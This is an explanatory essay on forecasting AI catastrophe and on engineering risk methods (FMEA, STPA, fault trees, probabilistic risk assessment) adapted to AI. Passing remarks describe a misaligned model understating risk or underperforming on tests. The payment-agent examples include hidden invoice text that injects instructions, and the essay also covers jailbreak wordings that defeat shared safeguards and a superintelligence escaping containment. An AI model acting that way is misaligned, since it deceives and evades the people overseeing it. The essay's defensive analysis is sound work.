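In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd's most striking example is from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance by the end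 of 2027 at 7%. Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd's comparison is an informal tally. He chose the questions and calculated no Brier scores, and he sits on the LEAP panel, so he was partly assessing his own forecasts. The groups also didn't all answer the same questions, and a chief executive's public remark is hard to compare with a survey answer. His ranking of the groups is therefore less reliable than his claim that most of them were too slow.

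Todd's examples support even that claim less strongly than their number suggests. A median forecast should turn out too low about half the time, so five independent forecasts would all be too low about 3% of the time by chance. But Todd's examples aren't independent, because several reflect the same surge in coding and mathematical ability. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

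In one of his examples, he says that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2025, far above what the panel expected for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the survey dates as November 20 to December 20, 2025, so AI had passed the panel's year-ahead forecast within six weeks of the survey's opening. Many panellists probably didn't know how good the models already were, which is a different mistake from misjudging how much they would improve in a year.

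Still, the 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote its questions before anyone knew the answers. The problem has also persisted. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and experts by 2030. In April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks at that success rate. If this task length grew as fast as the length for 50% success had recently grown, it would reach eight hours about six months later.

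### Language models as forecasters

ForecastBench, which FRI also runs, compares the forecasts of language models with those of people. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers during training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

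ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them into an index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the scale Harford uses, perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. He gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. All four scores are closer to 50 than to 100. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

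In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly more accurate than language models. By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), though this doesn't prove that they are equally accurate.

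Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but FRI concedes that its own comparison across two different sets of questions becomes less reliable with time.

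Market questions raise another difficulty, because forecasters can see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that submitting that price unchanged would earn an index score of 70.93 on these questions. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Much of the models' apparent skill on market questions could therefore come from the market participants whose forecasts set the price.

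A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus gives better evidence of near-parity between bots and humans than ForecastBench, because it compares the bots with current human forecasts rather than old ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

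Part of AI forecasters' advantage is the amount of research they can do. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he reports that its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

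In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts made by language models without human forecasters. Each week, every model in the ensemble chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook*, 2026).

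The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the ensemble as the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO publishes each model's forecast and the unweighted median of the four.

The launch forecasts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The table compares them with the human medians. All the questions concern the death of about a tenth of humanity or more, though their wording varies.

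| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' median estimate for 2050 is 6%, three times that of LEAP's experts and higher than even the experts' figure for rapid progress. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Opus 5 was the outlier, since the other three must have been at least 4.5% to produce a median of 6%.

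AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the score lands at a particular point in its predicted range. If AI improves faster than expected, with the score at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

AIRO also tracks smaller harms, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents involving misaligned AI. An event can reach a given severity level through deaths, illness or economic loss, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so these figures are not forecasts of deaths alone.

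### From short-range skill to catastrophe

FRI offers the ForecastBench results as a reason to take AIRO seriously, while granting that the two use different kinds of question. This requires a large extrapolation. A model forecasting next month's share prices can look up thousands of past months, and on many political questions it can start from a market price. An AI catastrophe has no past frequency, and traders have little reason to price a bet about 2100 accurately because it won't pay out for decades.

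The human evidence gives little support for the inference either. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who did best on short-range questions did not share a particular view of long-term risk. Only 38 questions have resolved, so this could change, and FRI expects to learn more when another batch resolves in 2030. For now, readers can't use forecasters' track records to choose between the 2% and the 12%.

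Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on forecasts of AI progress, where superforecasters' record is poor. LEAP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If only the slow and rapid scenarios were possible, with risks of 1% and 5% respectively, a one-in-four chance of rapid progress would reproduce the experts' forecast of 2% by 2050 (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%). A three-in-four chance would raise the forecast to 4%.

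A doubling is a serious error, but disagreement about what advanced AI would do is much larger. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Most of that gap would remain even with better forecasts of how fast AI will advance.

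Alexander reports that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show that the condition causes the outcome. For example, a very high capabilities score in March 2027 would be more likely if companies were racing and governments had not intervened, and those circumstances could themselves raise the risk. FRI is now testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

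### Asking AI about the risk from AI

AIRO's four models are less independent than four separate experts. OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic the other two. They learned from overlapping text, and when they search the web they can find estimates that human forecasters have published. If all four share a mistake, taking the median won't remove it.

The two companies also have a stake in the answer. Harford is uneasy about forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies, because predictions can shape events as well as describe them. A developer that trains its models to sound reassuring about AI could lower their risk estimates without intending to. A misaligned model might understate the danger to serve its own goals, much as some models underperform on tests. AIRO's figures are higher than the experts', so there is no obvious sign of understatement so far, but nobody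 knows the true risk, and even 6% could be too low.

AIRO's weekly forecasts can also change because it replaces its models as better ones appear. Suppose the four forecasts for 2050 are 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, and a new model that forecasts 7.5% replaces the one with the lowest forecast. The median rises from 6% to 7.25% although nothing has happened in the world. To separate the effect of new models from the effect of events, FRI would have to keep running the old models alongside the new ones.

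Despite all this, there is a good case for using such forecasts. Anyone who releases a model or passes a law already acts on some view of the risk, usually an unstated one. The alternative to a panel's median is often one prominent person's guess, such as the 25% chance of human extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A published probability with reasons attached at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute. AI forecasters can also answer hundreds of narrow questions, too many for a human panel. FRI's *AI-enabled biorisk memo* shows that human experts can usefully split a question about biological misuse by what the models can do.

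De Neufville points out that a single probability is of limited use to a decision maker, who also needs to know what would raise or lower it. An estimate of the risk of global catastrophe doesn't help the bank, but forecasts of whether criminals will get hold of a particular model, or how much money people will lose to online fraud, could feed directly into a risk scenario. The public can also check those forecasts against what happens. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

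## Finding out what could go wrong

Forecasters can only give a probability to an event that somebody has thought to ask about. Engineers in older industries have methods for listing what could go wrong, and researchers have tried several of these methods on AI. In most of them, people who know the system work together through a fixed series of prompts and fill in a diagram or a table.

### Choosing among a hundred techniques

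Koessler and Schuett began their 2023 review with IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100 techniques. They dropped those that cover only a company's own losses or leave out improbable disasters. They also dropped many methods for hardware reliability, because they thought AI catastrophes would involve technical, economic and political factors acting together, with hardware failure playing a small part. Finally, they excluded methods for preventing slips in routine work, because they knew of no routine task at an AI company that could lead to catastrophe if done badly.

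Koessler and Schuett kept ten techniques. Scenario analysis, the fishbone method and risk taxonomies help to identify risks. Causal mapping, cross-impact analysis, bow-tie analysis, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and the Delphi technique, a procedure for pooling expert forecasts, help to analyse them. Risk matrices, which grade risks by likelihood and severity, and checklists help to decide which risks need action. STPA isn't in the standard, but they added it because it deals with interactions between the parts of a system.

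Some of these exclusions now look less justified. Koessler and Schuett wrote that reliability methods would be worth reconsidering if companies used one AI system to control a dangerous one, or assigned employees to oversee one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a similar arrangement, in which people and other models supervise an agent that may be untrustworthy. Touzet and colleagues include failure mode analysis and fault trees, which had been excluded, among the methods worth adapting, and Wisakanto and colleagues build a structured search for hazards into their probabilistic method. AI companies seem to have moved more slowly. Mylius found that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops and internal discussions but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

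### What each method produces

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to an order, checks the bank details and sends the money. A manager has to approve any payment above $10,000.

Scenario analysis produces a few stories about the future. The participants might pick two driving forces, such as whether the company drops the manager's approval and whether criminals start using their own agents to write false invoices. Combining them gives four futures, and the group discusses what could go wrong in each. Koessler and Schuett like that this makes people consider more than one future. They also point out that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, and that the method gives no guidance on which forces to pick.

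A fishbone diagram shows the causes of a single bad event. The event is the fish's head, and the bones are categories of cause, such as equipment, people, procedures and management. Participants keep asking "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. In one aviation example, a tyre fails because the tyres don't match, which happened because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version. The diagram is quick to draw, but it can't show feedback loops, and a group that leaves out a category will probably miss the causes in it.

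A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories, and the empty categories are often the useful ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid of technical causes of misbehaviour against paths to catastrophe, and some cells stayed empty when they placed published scenarios in it. An empty cell may mean that the combination is impossible or that nobody has thought about it. For the payment agent, a grid could set who causes the trouble (a fraudster, an employee or the agent) against what the company loses (money or data). Fewer people would think of the agent emailing one supplier's prices to another than of a fraudster taking money. Good taxonomies take work, and one that Google DeepMind made for language models has 23 authors. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping at least two taxonomies for catastrophic risks, because any single one will probably miss something important.

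Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a ranked table. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps. Analysts list the functions of a device or the steps of a process and write down how each could fail, with what effect and from what cause. They then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

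A failure that someone is almost certain to catch scores 1 for detection, and one that nobody would notice scores 10. With invented scores, part of the table for the payment agent might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check bank details | Accepts a fraudster's account number | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| Match to an order | Pays the same invoice twice | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
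| Read the invoice | Misreads the amount | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Send the money | Empties the account in thousands of small payments | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The failure that could bankrupt the company ranks last. Rare disasters tend to rank low under this method because an occurrence score of 1 keeps the product of the scores small, and because a severity of 10 counts as only two and a half times a severity of 4, when the real loss might be thousands of times greater.

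A bow-tie diagram shows one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls are placed between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences. Fuller versions add escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control.

For the payment agent, the central event could be that money reaches a fraudster. One cause is an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use a new account number. Another is an email forged to look as if it came from a real supplier. The company defends against both with a list of approved bank accounts, backed up by the manager's approval for large sums. The right side shows the daily check of bank statements and a request to the bank to recall the payment. Escalation factors might include a manager who approves 200 payments a day and has stopped reading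 them, or an agent with permission to edit the list of approved accounts.

The two methods reveal different problems. The FMEA covers every step, so it includes the double payment, which a bow-tie about fraud would leave out. The bow-tie makes it obvious that one list guards against both kinds of fraud, so an agent able to edit that list removes the defence against both. Someone filling in the FMEA table row by row could easily miss this. Koessler and Schuett warn, though, that a bow-tie treats causes as separate, linear paths and often records what people already know. They also advise protecting some of these diagrams carefully, since an attacker could use one as a guide.

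Now suppose the agent makes no mistakes for six months. The manager raises the approval limit to $50,000, trusting the finance department's daily check to catch anything odd. The finance department cuts its check to once a month, trusting the manager's approval. A false invoice for $40,000 goes through, and nobody notices for three weeks. Both decisions were reasonable given what each side knew. An analyst who thought of this case could add it to the table or the diagram, but neither format does much to help an analyst think of it.

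### Accidents without a broken part

The engineer Nancy Leveson built a theory of accidents around cases like this. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) recount in *From Silos to Systems* that older methods such as FMEA treat an accident as a chain of failed components and human errors, an approach that missed new types of hazard as systems grew more complex and began to include software. In the early 2000s Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how people, machines and their surroundings interact. Her theory allows for broken parts, but software can also contribute to an accident while doing exactly what its specification requires, if the specification rests on a false assumption.

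Koessler and Schuett give an example from the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas. When an aircraft lands, its anti-skid system can briefly make the wheel-speed signal drop to zero. No part has failed, but the controllers that depend on the signal may be acting on wrong information about what the aircraft is doing. If the automatic brakes then do too little, the flight crew must realise in time that they have to brake by hand.

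On this view, an accident happens because whoever or whatever controls a process failed to keep it within safe limits. The controller may have lacked information, misunderstood the situation or acted too late. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA from the theory to search for such failures in advance.

### STPA applied to a model release

Suppose a developer is about to release a new version of a chatbot. An automated filter will score each answer for harmfulness and block those that score above a threshold. A human review team chooses the threshold and has to approve the new version. A release manager sets the launch date.

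The analysts start with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as criminals using the chatbot's help to steal from people, or ordinary users being unable to get help they need. The analysts then name the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, whereas most safety engineers would call the chatbot itself a hazard. Here the hazards are that the chatbot is giving users harmful answers and that it is refusing legitimate requests. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the chatbot must not give users harmful answers".

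The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the process and what information comes back:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Release manager | Sets the launch date | The review team's approval or objection |
| Review team | Approves the new version | Results of tests before release |
| Review team | Sets the filter's threshold | A log of blocked answers |
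| Filter | Blocks an answer | The text of the answer |

There is already a gap. The review team sees the answers that the filter blocked but not the ones it let through.

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. It might be missing when someone needs it, harmful when someone takes it, badly timed, or too long or too short. For the review team's approval, this gives:

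| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The team withholds approval from a version that repairs a serious weakness, so the weaker one stays in use |
| Harmful | The team approves a version whose filter works poorly in languages other than English |
| Badly timed | The team approves the version before engineers have finished changing it |
| Too long | The approval stays in force after engineers retrain the model |

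The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen or why a correct one might have no effect. For example, the approval might last too long because the engineers regard the retraining as minor and tell nobody, or because the reviewers know about it but see no reason for concern. Suppose the old model wrote 1,000 harmful answers a day and the filter blocked 950 of them. The retrained model writes just as many but words them differently, so the filter blocks only 600. The number reaching users rises from 50 a day to 400. In the review team's log, however, the number of blocked answers has fallen by more than a third, which looks like an improvement and might even lead the team to relax the threshold.

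An FMEA of the filter would list "lets harmful answers through" as a failure mode. But an analyst who looks only at the filter has little reason to ask how the reviewers will read a shorter log, and the problem continues because they misread it. The new requirements are therefore that the reviewers see a random sample of the answers the filter passed, and that their approval lapse whenever engineers change the model.

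Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA into a guide for AI systems, called PHASE. They widened the idea of a loss to include matters such as privacy and creativity. They also let a component change roles. For instance, a hospital's early-warning system normally advises doctors, but if the hospital obliges them to act on its alerts, the system becomes a controller, and the diagram has to show this. Because traditional STPA assumes fixed capabilities, they also added loss scenarios in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards, as with the retrained chatbot.

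### What happened when people tried them

In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Participants heard a five-minute introduction to each of two methods, FMEA and STPA, and discussed each method for about ten minutes. They liked the methods' structure, which their existing practices mostly lacked. They doubted that they could list every failure, and some couldn't see how to divide a large model into functions or how to analyse a model with no fixed use. A product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of the obstacles to adoption than of whether the methods work.

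Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, went further and applied both methods to a product that generates images from text. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then analysed three stages: the preparation of training data, the combination of the image model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the product.

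| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining model and filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Each method's list has 47 entries, but the lists differ. With both methods, the researchers found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words coined by particular social groups, a problem they hadn't seen in the literature. Only STPA revealed problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters, and the product team might never see the output filter's results. Outsiders rarely hear about such problems because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

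Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, so the six took 60 to 72 hours, on top of the workshops and interviews. That is little time, but the researchers call the results a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The same person also led both analyses of each stage, so what she noticed in one could have influenced the other. A fairer comparison would assign each method to a separate team.

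The three case studies behind PHASE covered a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses and, again, image generation. In the sepsis case, a doctor who trusts the alerts too much, or misunderstands them, could make a wrong diagnosis even if an audit of the model's accuracy found nothing wrong. Learning enough about a system to analyse it took time; for the insulin algorithm, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

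The best figures on how much work STPA takes come from outside AI. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made with hindsight, about software that Google's engineers could inspect line by line, and nobody has shown a comparable benefit for a large AI model. Still, two part-time engineers are a small expense for a company of that size. Mylius adds that analysts can start with the worst losses and reuse much of a control structure for later products.

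Most of this evidence concerns whether STPA reveals problems that people consider plausible. Its inventors say it identifies more causes than other methods, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is still in dispute and that it may find different causes rather than additional ones. They suggest starting with a bow-tie and saving STPA for complicated issues. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of work on machines such as self-braking cars, found that most studies consider only the system's operation after deployment, which leaves out training and the decision to release.

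### Nobody can show that the list is complete

Mylius argues that developers who lack a systematic method can't be confident that they have found every significant risk. This seems right, but a systematic method doesn't give them that confidence either. A reviewer can check that the analysts in an STPA with six control actions considered all 24 combinations of action and question, but nobody can check in the same way that the control structure includes everyone who matters. The chatbot example leaves out thieves who might copy the model and run it without the filter, and outside developers who might build it into products where nobody reads the logs.

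Rismani, Dobbe and Moon claim only that writing down the losses, the first step of the method, lets other people see what is missing and object, not that it forces anyone to think of every loss. Writing them down helps only if other people see the list and at least one of them would bear the harm.

A list of future failures is also as hard to test against experience as a model of catastrophes is. In the image-generation study, Rismani and colleagues instead compared their findings with the published literature, but this comparison shows only whether other people have raised the same concerns.

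The PHASE guide recommends having several analysts, chosen for their different backgrounds, work on the same system and compare their lists. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in a second catch are marked. Suppose one team lists 30 hazards and another lists 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there are 40 in total (24 ÷ 0.6). The two teams found 36 between them, so about four remain.

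The estimate depends on two unlikely assumptions, that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to miss hazards that are hard to imagine, and teams that have read the same papers will have the same ideas. If thinking alike led the teams to list 22 hazards in common instead of 18, the estimated total would drop to about 33. The teams would have found 32 of them, so the search would look almost finished.

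AI researchers read many of the same papers. Touzet and colleagues note that published risk scenarios tend to concentrate on a single domain, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. Mylius expects language models to take over some of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. Analysing a system several times would then take less work, but the extra analyses would add little if every team used the same model.

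## Fault trees, event trees and probabilistic risk assessment

Once assessors have listed what could go wrong, they must estimate how likely each one is. They can't do this for a rare accident by counting past cases, so engineers break the accident into smaller failures that are common enough to count, give each a probability and combine the results. This is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and its two main diagrams are the fault tree and the event tree.

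### How the trees work

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event at the top and works backwards through its causes. Junctions called gates connect the causes to the event. Under an AND gate, the event happens only if all the causes below it happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

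When the probabilities are small, the OR formula gives roughly their sum.

An AI agent that pays a company's suppliers should send money only to accounts on an approved list. In a fault tree for this agent, the top event could be that the list fails to stop a false invoice. This can happen in two ways. The fraudster's account may already be on the list, which has a probability of 2%. Alternatively, the agent may have permission to edit the list (true 40% of the time, because staff keep switching it on), and hidden text in the invoice may cause it to add the account (20%). The AND gate multiplies 0.4 by 0.2 to give 8%, and the OR gate combines this with the 2% to give 9.8%.

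A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the top event but would not if any one were removed. This tree has two. One contains only the already-listed account, and the other contains the permission and the hidden text. Multiplying the probabilities within each set and adding the results gives a quick estimate of the total, here 2% + 8% = 10%. The sets also show which failures to address first. If the company takes away the agent's permission to edit the list, the 8% set disappears and the failure rate drops to 2%.

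An event tree runs forwards. It starts with an initiating event, such as the arrival of a false invoice, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. If the initiating event happens f times a year, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ are the branches along one path, then

frequency of the outcome = f × P(B₁) × P(B₂ given B₁) × P(B₃ given B₁ and B₂)

Suppose 50 large false invoices arrive each year. The list misses 1 in 10, the manager misses 1 in 5 of those, and the bank fails to recover half of the resulting payments.

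| Path | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The list stops the invoice | 50 × 0.9 | 45 |
| The manager stops it | 50 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 4 |
| The company pays, and the bank recovers the money | 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The company pays and loses the money | 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fault tree supplied the 1 in 10 for the first branch. Reactor analysts combine the diagrams in the same way, using fault trees to estimate the probabilities of an event tree's branches. The word "given" in the formula matters because invoices that get past the list are probably better forgeries than most, so the manager's success rate on all invoices would be the wrong number to use.

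### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards against harmful requests: its training to refuse, a filter on the request and a filter on the answer. Each fails on 1% of harmful requests, and a harmful answer gets out only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.01³, or one in a million harmful requests.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. Perhaps the developer built them from the same underlying model, and none of them recognises a harmful request in a rare language. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p,

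P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The second is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The safeguards therefore fail together about once in a thousand requests, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The shared cause is a minimal cut set on its own, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change the total risk. It would shrink the second term, which is already negligible, and leave the first unchanged. Halving β would halve the risk. A developer would therefore do better to build one of the filters differently than to add another of the same kind.

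Nuclear engineers estimate β from records of pumps or valves that failed together. A developer could estimate it similarly by sending the same harmful requests to all three safeguards and counting the joint failures, though if these occur once in a thousand requests, the test would take many thousands of requests. Attackers pose a bigger difficulty because they look for the shared cause. Once somebody posts a wording that defeats all three safeguards, other people will copy it, and the share of harmful requests that succeed could rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

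### The Reactor Safety Study

Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1960 for systems that launch nuclear weapons. NASA experimented with them during the Apollo programme but then gave them up. The nuclear industry adopted them in the early 1970s.

Until the mid-1960s, the argument for reactor safety was that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the research group SaferAI, recounts that in 1966 experts recognised that a melting core could breach the barriers of a large reactor. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, which required estimates of their probability. One technical adviser asked whether they dared undertake such a study before they really knew how.

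The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its analysts examined two plants. They drew event trees for accidents such as a broken pipe, built fault trees for the emergency systems and filled them in with failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The NRC devoted an appendix to common-cause failures. Where the analysts couldn't model a dependence directly, they calculated a lower limit on the failure probability by assuming independence and an upper limit by assuming complete dependence, then took the geometric mean of the two. For the chatbot's three safeguards, the limits are 1 in a million and 1 in 100, so the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the figure from the beta factor. The geometric mean is a convenient midpoint, but it isn't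 based on how pumps or filters fail.

Critics attacked the study, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978. It approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more. It couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the stated margins of error were much too narrow. It also criticised the thin failure data, the statistics, the treatment of failures with a common cause and the very unclear writing. The group considered the executive summary, which compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites, a poor description of the study. In response, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

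The NRC issued that statement in January 1979. Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, published by the American Nuclear Society (ANS), credits this finding with restoring the study's reputation. By 1984 the NRC had draft guidance on how regulators could use PRA, and its benchmark for core damage is now a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor for each year of operation.

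### How good were the numbers?

By early 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core melts was 0.7. There were three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. If the estimate had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

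This comparison is a little unfair because the study covered two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time was roughly one in five. The estimate therefore looks defensible for the United States but too low for the world. Three accidents are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely, since they are compatible with anything from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 23,000.

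Fukushima also shows how much common causes of failure matter. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have made losing so many at once seem practically impossible. Human error is another weak point in the calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, objected that plant risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience showed.

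PRA has thus been better at showing which failures matter than at producing a reliable estimate of total risk. Even this conclusion rests heavily on one accident and was drawn with hindsight. AI assessors who borrow the method should expect no better, and they have no operating record comparable to the 14,500 reactor-years available for checking nuclear estimates.

### Fault trees for superintelligence

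*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) was an early attempt to apply fault trees to AI. It considers an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global catastrophe. The events and conditions in the tree come from the existing literature on superintelligence. Some concern the AI, and others concern the people who develop and manage it. The model also includes points at which someone could intervene to reduce the risk.

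A much simplified version would have an AND gate with three inputs: an AI improves itself to superintelligence, its goals are unsafe, and people fail to contain it. Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. People can use such a tree to find out where they disagree about the risk. One person may doubt that rapid self-improvement is possible, while another expects it but trusts the developers to give the AI safe goals.

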